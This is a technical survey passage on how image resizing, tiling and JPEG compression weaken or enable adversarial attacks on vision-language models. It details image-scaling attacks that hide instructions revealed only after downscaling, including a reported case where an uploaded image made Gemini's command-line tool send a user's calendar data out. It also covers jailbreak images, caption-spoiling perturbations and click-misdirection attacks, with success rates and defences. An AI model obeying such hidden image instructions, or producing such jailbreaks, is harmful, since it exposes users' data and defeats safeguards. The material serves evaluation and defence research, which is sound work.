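Open vision-language models prepare images in three main ways, and three models released in 2023 and 2024 illustrate them. LLaVA-1.5 accepts one square image of fixed size. InternVL 1.5 cuts the picture into square tiles and adds a small copy of the whole. Qwen2-VL keeps the picture near its original resolution and rounds each side to a multiple of 28 pixels. A photo of 1,000 × 750 pixels shows how far apart the results are:

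| Processor design | Example | What the encoder receives |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed square | LLaVA-1.5 | one image of 336 × 336 |
| Tiles | InternVL 1.5, with a limit of 12 tiles | the photo enlarged to 1,792 × 1,344 and cut into 12 tiles of 448 × 448, plus a 448 × 448 copy of the whole |
| Near-native resolution | Qwen2-VL | one image of 1,008 × 756 |

The first processor shrinks the perturbation by a factor of more than two, the second stretches it by almost 1.8, and the third barely changes its size. For LLaVA-1.5, the preprocessing also depends on the implementation. The original code pads the photo to a square before shrinking it, while Hugging Face's version by default shrinks the shorter side to 336 pixels and crops the longer one, which removes a quarter of the width. Two researchers who report results on LLaVA-1.5 may therefore have attacked different parts of the same photo.

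When an image is tiled, the model receives the perturbation twice, stretched in the tiles and shrunk in the copy of the whole image. A fine pattern may survive in the tiles but disappear from the copy. In this example, tile edges also fall every 250 pixels of the original photo, so they can split a localized perturbation or a written word.

Size also matters because the encoders of these three models divide an image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels and multiply each patch by the same set of learned weights. An attack optimizes each pixel change for its position within a patch. Suppose the perturbation covers columns 140 to 153 of a 336-pixel image, which exactly fill one column of patches. Enlarging the image to 364 pixels moves that strip to between about 151.7 and 166.8, across the patch boundary at 154. About 15% of the strip now falls in one patch and 85% in the next, so the learned weights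 multiply different parts of the pattern than they did during optimization.

Resizing an image by less than 1% can still erase fine detail in parts of it. Going from 1,000 to 1,008 pixels wide makes the new pixel positions drift in and out of line with the old ones eight times across the width. Alternating stripes of +8 and −8 survive where the positions line up but average to zero where a new pixel falls midway between two old ones. The stripes therefore remain in some vertical bands and disappear in others. An image whose sides are already multiples of 28 avoids this, provided it stays within the processor's size limits.

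These calculations describe the perturbation and are only weak evidence of how often the attack succeeds. In the study of AI reviewers described earlier, which tested a multimodal model, the attack retained about 0.89 of its effect after resizing alone, under the same assumption about clean figures. Attacks that depend on finer patterns could lose much more.

### The same method in different libraries

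Image libraries can use different weights for the same resizing method. In *Adversarial Preprocessing*, Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020) read the source code of three libraries. Bilinear resizing in OpenCV and TensorFlow used a window two pixels wide at every shrink factor, while Pillow widened the window to twice the shrink factor. The two versions therefore give similar results for small reductions but differ more as the reduction grows.

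Newer software is still divided. *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (2026) audited recent versions and found that Pillow widens its filter window when it shrinks an image, as do PyTorch and JAX with antialiasing on. The library scikit-image blurs the image first, by an amount that depends on the shrink factor. OpenCV's bicubic and Lanczos methods still use a fixed window, although its area method averages every pixel.

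How much of a perturbation survives resizing can depend on whether the resizer uses antialiasing. Suppose an image of 672 × 672 pixels is resized to 224 × 224, and the perturbation raises only the centre pixel of each 3 × 3 block by 8 levels. Bilinear resizing without antialiasing copies exactly those pixels, so the model receives the full 8-level increase. Antialiased bilinear resizing and area resizing both give the centre pixel a weight of 1/9, which reduces the increase to 0.89 of a level.

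Knowing the machine-learning framework does not identify the resizing code either, because a framework may use another library's. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021), which compared libraries because resizing affects quality scores for generated pictures, notes that MXNet's resizing function called OpenCV and that Keras used TensorFlow's.

The choice of image library also affects results on clean images. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) used a synthetic 6 × 6 pixel image to magnify the differences between libraries, and found clear gaps between tools that nominally ran the same method. Pillow and OpenCV also rounded differently. The gaps were much smaller on real photos, but still large enough to make a trained network give wrong predictions. It is therefore unsafe to compare attack results from one library with a clean baseline from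 another, particularly when the attack's effect is only a few points.

### A benchmark that put the preprocessing back

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) provided an early measurement of how skipping resizing or cropping affects tests of attacks on image classifiers. Their paper, *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, studied attacks that optimize a perturbation on one model, the substitute, and use it against others, the victims. They found that earlier studies often fed perturbed images straight into the victim model or only resized them to its input size. In deployment, a typical classifier would first resize the image to 256 × 256 and then crop the centre to 224 × 224.

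The benchmark uses 5,000 photos that all of its victim models classify correctly. With a basic sign-step attack, a ResNet-50 substitute and a budget of 8/255, the victims' average accuracy on perturbed images was 86.16% without preprocessing and 87.79% when each victim used its own default preprocessing. The error rate fell from 13.84% to 12.21%, a retained effect of about 0.88, assuming that the victims also classify the clean photos correctly without preprocessing.

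That loss is small compared with the sevenfold increase in perturbation size that Sitawarin and colleagues reported, but their attacks depended on repeated queries. The transferred perturbations in the benchmark had a fixed budget and used no feedback from the victim. They also transferred poorly even without preprocessing, so their success rate had little room to fall. Li and colleagues saw similar declines with other substitutes and attack methods. None of the victims was a multimodal model, so the direction of the result is more useful than its size.

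### Pictures that change when a system shrinks them

So far the attacker has lost whatever M ignores. An image-scaling attack turns this to the attacker's advantage. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, introduced an automated method for making pictures whose content changes dramatically after scaling. The attacker starts with a harmless large picture S and a small target picture T, and looks for the smallest change Δ that makes the scaled result match the target:

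minimize ‖Δ‖², with every value of M(S + Δ) within a small tolerance of T.

The optimization needs only the scaling method and the output size, not a neural network, because the model will receive an ordinary, undamaged picture of something else.

Quiring and colleagues explained why such a Δ can be nearly invisible. Let β be the shrink factor and σ the width of the weighting window, both measured in one direction. The share of the large picture's pixels that affect the result is at most (σ/β)². For bilinear resizing without antialiasing, σ is 2, so at a shrink factor of 5 at most 16% of the pixels affect the result. Because 5 is an odd whole number, each window falls exactly on one pixel, so the true share is 1 in 25, or 4%. The attacker changes only those pixels, so a viewer still sees the original picture. The share is even smaller for a larger upload.

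The tests used 600 photos with shrink factors from 2 to 10, and an image classifier checked whether the scaled picture passed for the target. The attack succeeded against all the libraries, with its lowest rate, 87%, against Pillow's bilinear method. In addition, 36 people looked at the full-size pictures. They usually failed to notice the hidden image with OpenCV and TensorFlow at shrink factors above 5, but always noticed it with Pillow's antialiased bilinear and bicubic methods, because the attacker had to change so many pixels. An evaluation of this attack needs to measure both success rate and visibility, because success rates alone would suggest that antialiasing hardly helps.

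### Defences, and an objection to them

Quiring and colleagues proposed two kinds of defence. The first is to resize with a method that uses every pixel, preferably area resizing, which weights them all equally. This is slower, can blur detail and leaves faint traces of the hidden picture. The second keeps the existing resizing method but first repairs the pixels it will use. A median filter replaces each of these pixels with the middle value of its surroundings, while a faster random filter replaces it with a randomly chosen neighbour. To set the median to a value of their choice, attackers must change about half of the surrounding pixels, which people would notice.

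*Decamouflage* (2020) argued that these defences were incompatible with existing scaling algorithms and that repairing the pixels lowered image quality, so it proposed detecting the attack instead. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023), which shares authors with the work on the defences, compared two ways to do this. The frequency method looks for regular peaks in the image's frequency spectrum, which appear because the changed pixels sit at regular intervals. The pixel method compares the pixels that the resize uses with their neighbours or with a reconstructed image. Both methods detected 99% to 100% of attacks that replaced the whole image. When the attack changed only a small area, the frequency method detected 90% and the pixel method at least 75%. Only the pixel method still worked against an attacker who knew about the detector,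 and the paper recommends using both.

Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, pointed out that the defences had been tested against attackers who wanted to hide a complete picture. An attacker can instead hide an ordinary adversarial perturbation in the pixels that the resize uses. To get past the median filter, the perturbation needs to move each median only slightly. Few pixels have values between the old median and the new one, so the attacker needs to change only a few. Adding this idea to existing black-box attacks on classifiers got around four of five defences: the median filter and three early detectors. It did not get around the random filter, which on average gives every pixel equal weight and so leaves no ignored pixels to exploit. The classifier behind that filter was still open to ordinary attacks.

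In tests on face photos, an attack at the model's own resolution of 224 × 224 needed a median perturbation of 3.58 after 20,000 queries, measured as the L2 norm divided by the shrink factor. An attack through OpenCV's bilinear resize needed 1.17 from 672 × 672 pixels and 0.70 from 1,120 × 1,120. These perturbations are 3.1 and 5.1 times smaller, almost exactly matching the shrink factors of 3 and 5. This would be expected if the attack placed the same perturbation in the one pixel out of 9 or 25 that the resize copies, because the L2 norm would stay the same and dividing it by the shrink factor would produce the gain.

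The advantage therefore depends on how the evaluator defines the budget. Gao and colleagues point out that it doesn't apply when the budget limits the largest change to any pixel value, such as 8/255, because the pixels that matter must still change by the full amount. They also tested the attack with 100 photos on Tencent's commercial image-analysis service. With an L2 limit of 2, it succeeded on 51.7% of photos after 3,000 queries per photo, compared with 21.8% for the version that ignored scaling.

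### From classifiers to AI assistants

Language models let attackers use written instructions as the target picture. In 2025 Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* described images that look harmless at full size but contain a readable instruction after downscaling. This is a form of prompt injection, in which a model treats text planted in its input as a command. The security company demonstrated the attack on Google's Gemini command-line tool, web interface and API, Vertex AI Studio and Google Assistant, and on the AI product Genspark. In one case an uploaded image caused the command-line tool to send a user's calendar data to an outside address.

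That result also depended on the tool being connected to other applications through a service that, by default, approved every action without asking the user. Trail of Bits first had to identify each system's resizing method by sending test patterns. The post reports successful demonstrations without success rates, so it shows that the attack was practical on those systems at the time but not how reliable it was.

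Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploads instead of downscaling them. If a system does transform an image, it should show the user a preview of what the model receives. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size image, which made the attack harder to notice. The company considers the strongest defence to be requiring the user's explicit confirmation before text inside an image can trigger a sensitive action. It advises against relying on whichever resizing method seems least vulnerable.

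The formula for ignored pixels supports the limit on upload dimensions. If no upload is more than twice the model's input size in either direction, even bilinear resizing without antialiasing gives every pixel some weight. A preview helps a person who uploads a picture, but not an agent that collects images from web pages unsupervised.

A follow-up with automatic optimization offers only weak evidence about downscaling attacks. *Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) adjusted 20 large images using feedback from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and reported success in 87% and 91% of trials for two search methods, though its abstract gives 84.5%. The paper calls the changes imperceptible, but the average distances it reports correspond to typical changes of about 18 and 22 levels per pixel value, well over twice the usual budget. Success also stayed between 86% and 92% whichever resizing method was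 used, whereas an attack that exploited the weights of a particular resizing method should depend on the method much more. The paper did not test the same images at full size, so it is unclear whether downscaling contributed anything.

### Instructions that antialiasing does not remove

In a more careful study, *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) achieved the same outcome with a different method. They used an image generator to work the shapes of letters into textured scenes such as foliage or woven cloth. An attack counted as successful if a model didn't report the hidden text at 512 × 512 pixels but did report it after the image was shrunk. They fixed the set of 300 test images before querying any of the four commercial models.

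| Size after shrinking from 512 × 512 | Average ASR |
|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 5.60% |

The effect is strong only at 64 × 64 pixels, far below the input sizes of the open models above. Zhao and colleagues describe that size as a controlled stress test. The low rates at the larger sizes may be partly due to chance, because a model can mention faint text in one description of a picture and miss it in the next. Repeating the 512-pixel query would show how often this happens.

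Area resizing, the method that Quiring and colleagues favoured, barely helped, changing the ASR from 68% to 67% in a separate test of 100 images at 64 × 64 pixels. JPEG compression followed by area resizing gave 69%. This is probably because these letters are coarse patterns of light and dark, which fine texture obscures at full size. Averaging prevents the aliasing that the earlier attacks relied on, but here it removes the texture and makes the letters readable.

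Zhao and colleagues had more success with a detector that compares the text a model reads in the full-size image with what it reads in nine smaller versions, made at three sizes with three methods. The detector rejects an image if the same text, absent at full size, repeatedly appears in the smaller versions. It lowered the attack success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%, and from 42.5% to 15.0% after one round of adapting the attack to the detector. It rejected none of 110 clean images, which is encouraging, but 110 images are too few to estimate a low false-alarm rate. It also requires running the model ten times per image.

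The choice of judge strongly affected these figures. Under a stricter rule for what counts as reading the hidden text, the ASR without the detector was 15.7% instead of 61.4%, and the detector lowered it to 5.7%. In a test with web agents, the images made two models notice the hidden instructions far more often, but harmful actions rose only from 2.33% to 4.00% in one and from 1.67% to 3.67% in the other. A system can read an instruction without following it, so an evaluation should report the rates of reading and following separately.

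### Which image to inspect

A moderator who views an uploaded picture at full size, or an automatic safety filter, may see different content from what the model receives. A filter that is a vision model has its own input size and resizing method, so it and the model it protects resize the same file differently. The model's version can therefore contain text or a perturbation that the filter's version lacks.

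Evaluators can check what the model receives by saving the array that the processor passes to the encoder, reversing the normalization, and inspecting the resulting image. For a model that uses tiles, they need to inspect every tile and the small copy of the whole image, since hidden text might be readable only in that copy. If a person approves an action based on the full-size image, evaluators also need to compare it with the processed version, because a mismatch is a warning sign.

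Some benchmarks store their images at the model's input size to save space or simplify the code. Resizing then changes nothing, so it doesn't weaken perturbations, and a scaling attack has no ignored pixels to use. Results on these benchmarks can therefore overstate the success of fragile perturbations and miss scaling attacks altogether.

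## JPEG and other lossy image compression

JPEG compression rounds the strengths of wave patterns within small blocks of the image, whereas conversion to 8 bits rounds individual pixel values. JPEG rounds fine patterns much more coarsely than broad ones, because people are less likely to notice errors in fine detail. A finely patterned perturbation can therefore disappear while a smooth one of the same size survives. In tests on multimodal models, JPEG compression at quality 90 removed nearly all of one attack's effect but only about a tenth of another's.

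### How JPEG encodes a picture

The encoder first converts red, green and blue into a brightness value Y and two colour-difference values, Cb and Cr. Brightness is a weighted sum:

Y = 0.299 R + 0.587 G + 0.114 B.

Cb and Cr measure how much blue and red differ from the brightness. Most software then averages each 2 × 2 block of pixels in these two colour channels, which halves their width and height. This step, called chroma subsampling, removes fine colour detail even at a high quality setting. Suppose a perturbation raises red by 8 levels and lowers green by 4 at one pixel, and does the reverse at the next. The brightness changes by less than 0.1 of a level and the averaging cancels the colour change, so the pattern disappears. Lossy WebP, a newer format, always stores colour at half resolution.

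Next, the encoder cuts each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 values, subtracts 128 from each value and applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT). The DCT describes a block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from a uniform patch to a fine checkerboard, and gives each pattern a coefficient for its strength. For values f(x, y), with x and y running from 0 to 7, the coefficient at horizontal frequency u and vertical frequency v is

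F(u, v) = ¼ c(u) c(v) Σ f(x, y) cos((2x + 1)uπ/16) cos((2y + 1)vπ/16),

where the sum runs over all 64 pixels, and c is 1/√2 at frequency 0 and 1 at every other frequency.

The encoder loses information when it divides each DCT coefficient by a step size from a quantization table and rounds the result to a whole number. The DCT itself loses almost none. The decoder multiplies by the same step sizes, reverses the DCT, enlarges the colour channels, converts back to red, green and blue, and rounds and clips each value to the range from 0 to 255.

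The quality setting scales the quantization tables. In libjpeg, the most common JPEG library, quality 50 uses the example tables from the JPEG standard unchanged, quality 75 roughly halves their step sizes, and quality 90 divides them by about five. The standard does not define a quality scale, and other programs may use different tables, so "quality 90" has an exact meaning only when the software is also named.

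### One pattern at four quality settings

Take a perturbation that consists only of the finest diagonal pattern, u = v = 7, with an amplitude of 8 levels. No pixel changes by more than 8, so it fits a budget of 8/255. The squared cosines add up to 4 along each axis, which gives a coefficient of ¼ × 8 × 4 × 4 = 32. The standard brightness table has a step of 99 for this pattern. If the clean block contains none of the pattern, the result depends only on the quality setting:

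| Quality | Step | 32 divided by the step | Rounded | Decoded coefficient | Amplitude after decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 10 | 3.2 | 3 | 30 | 7.5 levels |
| 90 | 20 | 1.6 | 2 | 40 | 10 levels |
| 75 | 50 | 0.64 | 1 | 50 | 12.5 levels |
| 50 | 99 | 0.32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Stronger compression makes this pattern larger between quality 95 and quality 75, but removes it at quality 50. The pattern disappears abruptly. By libjpeg's formula, the step at quality 68 is 63, which nearly doubles the pattern's amplitude to 15.75 levels. At quality 67 the step is 65, which erases the pattern. Rounding the pixel values first raises the coefficient to about 33 and moves this cut-off by one quality point. A real perturbation mixes many patterns, so these jumps partly average out. Still, the decoded perturbation can exceed the attacker's budget, and a test at a single quality setting may be unrepresentative.

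JPEG preserves broad patterns better than fine ones. A pattern with an amplitude of 8 at the lowest horizontal frequency has a coefficient of about 45. At quality 50 the quantization step is 11, so the coefficient decodes to 44 and the pattern keeps 97% of its strength.

Whether a perturbation survives JPEG compression also depends on the clean image. At quality 50, the coefficient of the finest pattern is rounded to a multiple of 99. A clean coefficient of 45 rounds to 0, but adding a perturbation of 32 makes it 77, which rounds to 99. Compression has then roughly tripled the perturbation instead of removing it. In smooth areas such as sky, most fine-detail coefficients are close to zero, so small perturbations usually disappear. In grass or hair, more of them survive, though distorted.

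### Perturbation budget and step size

A perturbation with random signs spreads its strength evenly over the 64 patterns. If it changes every brightness value by 8 levels up or down, a typical coefficient is also about 8. The table below counts the patterns for which the step is large enough to round a coefficient of a given size to zero, assuming libjpeg's brightness table and clean coefficients of zero:

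| Coefficient | Quality 90 | Quality 75 | Quality 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 18 of 64 | 43 of 64 | 53 of 64 |
| 16 | 0 of 64 | 25 of 64 | 43 of 64 |
| 32 | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 | 25 of 64 |

Doubling the perturbation offsets doubling the quantization step. If the attack picks the signs for red, green and blue independently, a budget of 8/255 changes brightness by only about 5 levels, so compression removes somewhat more than the first row suggests. By this estimate, quality 90 should leave most of the brightness part of a 16/255 perturbation in place. Some attacks with budgets that large still fail at quality 90, so erasure can't fully explain why they fail.

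Earlier experiments on image classifiers found the same dependence on perturbation size. *A Study of the Effect of JPG Compression on Adversarial Images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016) found that compression often restored the correct label when the perturbation was small, but was much less effective against large perturbations. In 2018, Das and colleagues used compression in a defence called SHIELD, which retrained classifiers on compressed images and randomly varied the compression from block to block. However, attackers can adapt to compression, as the section on attacks optimized through the processing steps explains.

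### Jailbreak images

The sharpest drop comes from *Seeing No Evil*, whose attack makes a model pay less attention to its safety instructions and more to the image. The test used Qwen-VL and the 100 harmful prompts of JailbreakBench, a public set of such requests:

| Processing | ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 or 0.02 | 91% |
| Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 | 19% |
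| Brightness and contrast raised by 10% | 85% |
| Brightness and contrast lowered by 10% | 16% |
| Shrinking to 0.9 of the size and enlarging again | 10% |
| Slight blur (3 × 3 pixels) | 9% |
| JPEG at quality 90 | 6% |
| JPEG at quality 50 | 6% |

The paper's default budget is 16/255, but several of its experiments use 32/255, and it gives neither the budget nor the clean baseline for this test. The 6% at both quality settings looks like a floor, and an older attack in the same test also drops from 61% to 5% and 6%. Qwen-VL probably answers about 5–6% of the prompts whatever the image, in which case the attack has almost no effect after compression. With only 100 prompts, the difference between 6% and 10% could easily be chance.

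The size of the compression error does not explain the drop. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise of 0.02 changes a typical value by about 5 levels, and it lowers the attack's success rate by one percentage point. Based on the step sizes above, compression at quality 90 changes the brightness by roughly 4 levels, but it lowers the success rate by 86 points.

The type of error probably matters more. Random noise, like ordinary rounding error, has effects on the attacker's loss that mostly cancel out. JPEG, blur and resizing weaken fine detail, including the perturbation's, and the effects of this do not cancel out. Chroma subsampling could weaken the perturbation further if much of it is in the colours. The attack also fails after a 10% reduction in brightness and contrast, even though this erases none of the pattern, so compression may only need to change the perturbation moderately to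 defeat the attack.

The paper suggests that spreading the perturbation evenly over the image may make it robust to common transformations. This explanation fits the results for mild noise but not for JPEG, blur or resizing.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking*, give the clean baselines that the Qwen-VL test lacks. They compared two ways to optimize a single image that makes a model answer many different harmful prompts. The older method trains the image to make the model continue sentences that are already toxic. The new one keeps that training for about 80% to 90% of the optimization steps. In the remaining steps, it trains the image to make the model produce toxic words after harmless openings such as "Humans need clean air". Both used a budget of 32/255. The rates below come from the safety model Llama Guard 3, on the prompt sets AdvBench and HarmBench. The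 last column is the retained effect at quality 90, calculated from the published rates:

| Model and prompts | Attack | Clean image | No compression | Quality 95 | Quality 90 | Retained effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP, AdvBench | older | 62.1% | 77.9% | 75.3% | 60.8% | −0.08 |
| InstructBLIP, AdvBench | new | 62.1% | 83.6% | 82.9% | 65.6% | 0.16 |
| LLaVA-1.5, AdvBench | older | 16.9% | 25.5% | 16.7% | 15.9% | −0.12 |
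| LLaVA-1.5, AdvBench | new | 16.9% | 58.6% | 39.7% | 34.8% | 0.43 |
| InstructBLIP, HarmBench | older | 56.3% | 73.7% | 70.3% | 66.7% | 0.60 |
| InstructBLIP, HarmBench | new | 56.3% | 84.8% | 81.5% | 71.2% | 0.52 |
| LLaVA-1.5, HarmBench | older | 39.2% | 48.0% | 43.3% | 40.8% | 0.18 |
| LLaVA-1.5, HarmBench | new | 39.2% | 75.5% | 52.0% | 49.5% | 0.28 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that compression nearly neutralizes the older attack and that the new one is robust. The new attack does have the higher ASR after compression in all four comparisons, but the clean image alone accounts for much of it. On InstructBLIP with AdvBench, compression lowers the new attack's ASR from 83.6% to 65.6%, while the clean image achieves 62.1%. The attack's advantage over the clean image therefore falls from 21.5 percentage points to 3.5. On the same model with HarmBench, the older attack retains slightly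 more of its effect than the new one.

The clean images in this comparison were not compressed, so the two negative values may mean that compression also lowers the clean rate slightly. They may instead be noise, since the gains before compression were small.

The choice of judge changes the result even more. On LLaVA-1.5 with AdvBench, compression at quality 95 cuts the new attack's ASR from 58.6% to 39.7% when the judge is Llama Guard 3, and from 12.7% to 0.1% when it is Detoxify, a classifier for abusive language. Compression apparently reduced abusive language far more than it reduced compliance with harmful requests.

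Detoxify also found an increase on InstructBLIP. JPEG quality 95 raised the older attack's rate of toxic answers from 7.8% to 17.9% on AdvBench and from 7.7% to 21.7% on JailbreakBench, while quality 90 lowered the rates to 1.7% and 4.3%. The paper does not explain this. The worked example shows that light compression can enlarge parts of a perturbation, but nobody has tested whether that happened here.

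### Wrong descriptions and wrong clicks

Attacks that only need to degrade an answer can survive compression much better. *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) introduced VEV-UAP, which optimizes one perturbation to add to any picture. It disturbs the middle layers of the vision encoder and needs neither the prompt nor the language model. The perturbation had a budget of 16/255 and was trained on 200,000 photos.

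In the captioning test, a model describes 5,000 other photos in about ten words each. An attack succeeds if the new caption scores below 0.7 for similarity in meaning to the original, where identical texts score 1. Because the model's answers vary by chance, the baseline compares two of its captions for the same clean picture.

| Model | Vision encoder | Clean | No compression | Quality 90 | Retained effect |
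|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP, 336 × 336 | 9.2% | 95.3% | 49.1% | 0.46 |
| LLaVA | CLIP, 224 × 224 | 7.6% | 96.7% | 52.0% | 0.50 |
| InstructBLIP | EVA-CLIP | 6.9% | 99.1% | 88.9% | 0.89 |
| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP | 35.0% | 97.7% | 90.4% | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | its own | 24.8% | 98.7% | 94.2% | 0.94 |

Before compression, the attack succeeds at least 95% of the time on all five models. After compression, the success rates differ widely, but models with the same vision encoder have similar rates. InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 have different language models but share an encoder, and the attack uses the same perturbation on both, so their similar results are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

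Retained effect again depends on the definition of success. With a stricter similarity threshold of 0.6, it falls from 0.46 to 0.36 on LLaVA-1.5.

The clean pictures were again uncompressed, which makes one result hard to interpret. On InstructBLIP, the captioning ASR of an older attack that targets the encoder's final output rose from 42.9% to 48.2% after compression. Compression may have strengthened the perturbation, or it may have changed the captions by itself. Captions of compressed clean pictures would help to separate these two effects.

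*MissClick* tests attacks with and without image compression or blur on models that locate buttons on a screen. Its untargeted attack counts as a success if the model clicks anywhere outside the correct element. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, the attack success rate is 75.07% on OS-Atlas and 72.93% on UGround. A fixed JPEG compression or blur lowers these rates to between 13.09% and 20.92%.

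Compression itself causes some of the remaining errors. The attack test includes only tasks that the model solves on the clean screenshot. As noted earlier, compression lowers OS-Atlas's clean accuracy by about five points, so at least 5.9% of the tasks it had solved now fail even without an attack. Subtracting these failures leaves a retained effect of roughly 0.10 to 0.20.

The drop is larger for the targeted version, which must move the click into a particular region. Its attack success rate falls from 44.86% on OS-Atlas and 62.67% on UGround to between 2.25% and 4.55%, a relative loss of roughly 90% or more.

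### Possible reasons for the spread

None of these experiments was designed to explain why attacks differ under compression, so the explanations below are inferences from the results and the arithmetic.

Part of the spread comes from different baselines. The larger drop, from 92% to 6%, was on Qwen-VL, which refuses most harmful prompts without an attack, while the drop from 83.6% to 65.6% was on InstructBLIP, which answers most of them. After subtracting the baseline, both attacks have lost most of their effect.

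The perturbation budget doesn't explain how much of an attack's effect survives compression. The perturbation that spoils captions uses a budget of 16/255 and retains 0.46 to 0.94 of its effect, whereas the jailbreak images use 32/255 and never retain more than 0.60. For any given attack, though, a larger budget should help, because more coefficients survive the rounding.

Frequency content may better explain why compression weakens some attacks more than others. A perturbation that must work on thousands of different photos cannot depend on any one photo's exact pixels, which may favour broad, repeated patterns. A jailbreak image is optimized from a single picture over thousands of steps, so it can rely on fine detail that compression removes. Measuring how much of each perturbation lies at each frequency would test this explanation directly.

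Whether an attack survives JPEG compression also depends on the task. Almost any confusion about the picture will spoil a caption, whereas a jailbreak must produce a particular kind of answer and a targeted click needs the right coordinates. The false alarms in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, which mostly survived quality 75, also need only a single verdict of "unsafe". Untargeted clicks don't fit this pattern, because the attack mostly failed even though any wrong position would have counted as a success. This may be because a click can shift slightly and still land on the correct button, so a weakened perturbation has no visible effect.

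The size of the saved picture could also change the result, because JPEG blocks are always 8 × 8 pixels. If an attacker doubles the width and height before saving, a pattern that alternated every pixel now alternates every two. This moves it from the coarsest part of the quantization table towards the middle. At quality 50, the quantization steps on the table's diagonal fall from 99 to between about 29 and 68. If the model's processor then shrinks the picture again, more of the perturbation may survive than if the picture had been saved at the smaller size. Results that two papers report at "quality 90" may therefore come from different tests if the pictures were compressed at different sizes.

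### Compression before the attack

In the attacks described so far, compression came after the perturbation. Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) reversed the order in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*. They compressed and decoded a clean image x, then added a perturbation η. The classifier received C(x) + η, where C is compression followed by decoding, instead of C(x + δ), where δ is a perturbation added before compression. The attack needed no gradient through JPEG because the compression was already finished.

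In the worked example, a coefficient of 32 becomes 0 if it is added before compression at quality 50, but if it is added afterwards, it reaches the model changed only by the ordinary rounding of pixel values.

Evans and colleagues argue that the compressed picture is also easier to attack. A classifier's margin is its score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. For small changes, the distance to a wrong answer is about the margin divided by the length of its gradient. Compression removes detail that supports the correct answer, which can shrink the margin, so a smaller perturbation is enough to cause an error.

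Their experiments support this only in part. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, a single-step gradient attack lowered the accuracy of the network ResNet-18 to 23.4%, and the same kind of attack on JPEG-compressed photos lowered it to 8.5%. They describe the budgets as identical, but list defaults of 0.01 for the ordinary attack and 0.02 for the one after JPEG, and the ordinary result here used 0.03.

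The results on CIFAR-10 include a measure of distortion, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in which higher values mean less distortion:

| Attack on ResNet-18 | Accuracy | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.98% | not applicable |
| Single step, budget 0.06 | 18.72% | 24.18 dB |
| JPEG, then single step | 13.14% | 29.66 dB |
| PCA, then single step | 18.11% | 24.08 dB |
| PatchSVD, then single step | 17.21% | 24.04 dB |

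PCA and PatchSVD compress a picture by keeping only its strongest patterns of variation. At almost the same distortion as the ordinary attack, they lower accuracy by a further 0.6 and 1.5 points, which is a small amplification. JPEG has a bigger effect with less distortion, but the results don't include accuracy on compressed pictures without an attack. Compression alone could therefore account for part of the difference, particularly since a CIFAR picture has only 16 JPEG blocks. A stronger, many-step attack reduced accuracy to zero with and without compression, so that result can't show whether compression amplifies the attack.

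The paper's formal argument does not establish amplification either. It assumes a limit on how fast the classifier's scores can change and concludes that the distance to a wrong answer is at most the margin divided by that limit, but the assumption implies that the distance is at least that large. A smaller margin lowers this minimum but does not prove that a small successful perturbation exists. The case for amplification therefore depends on the experiments, which covered image classifiers but no multimodal models.

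The threat also requires access to the picture after compression. Someone who uploads a file to a platform that compresses it controls only x + δ, the picture before compression. An attacker could download a compressed picture, perturb it and upload it again, but the platform would probably compress it a second time.

That second compression can be unusually effective at removing the perturbation. After decoding, the clean image's coefficients lie almost exactly on whole multiples of the quantization step sizes. If the second compression uses the same quantization tables and block positions, it rounds the perturbed coefficients back to those multiples and removes nearly every change smaller than half a step. Resizing or cropping between the two compressions usually shifts the coefficients away from these multiples, so more of the perturbation remains.

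Benchmarks such as ImageNet distribute their photos as JPEG files, so the photos have already been compressed before an attack perturbs them. Compressing them again may remove more of the attack if the photos were perturbed at their original size than if they were resized first, even at the same quality setting. Evaluators should therefore report how they prepared the clean photos as well as how they compressed the perturbed ones.

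## Sample rates, bit depth and audio codecs

A recording goes through much the same steps as an image before reaching a model, but the steps differ in importance. Rounding to 16 bits barely affects most audio attacks. Resampling removes every frequency above a fixed limit. The damage from lossy compression depends heavily on the attack and the codec. In tests on audio language models, one attack's success rate fell to 0% after compression, while another's stayed at 88%.

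### From waveform to encoder

Digital audio is a series of samples, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. Attack code usually stores them as floating-point numbers between −1 and 1. A WAV file normally stores each sample as a 16-bit integer from −32,768 to 32,767, so one step is 1/32,768, or about 0.00003, on the floating-point scale. An 8-bit image divides its range into 255 steps and a 16-bit recording into 65,535, so the audio step is 257 times finer relative to the full range.

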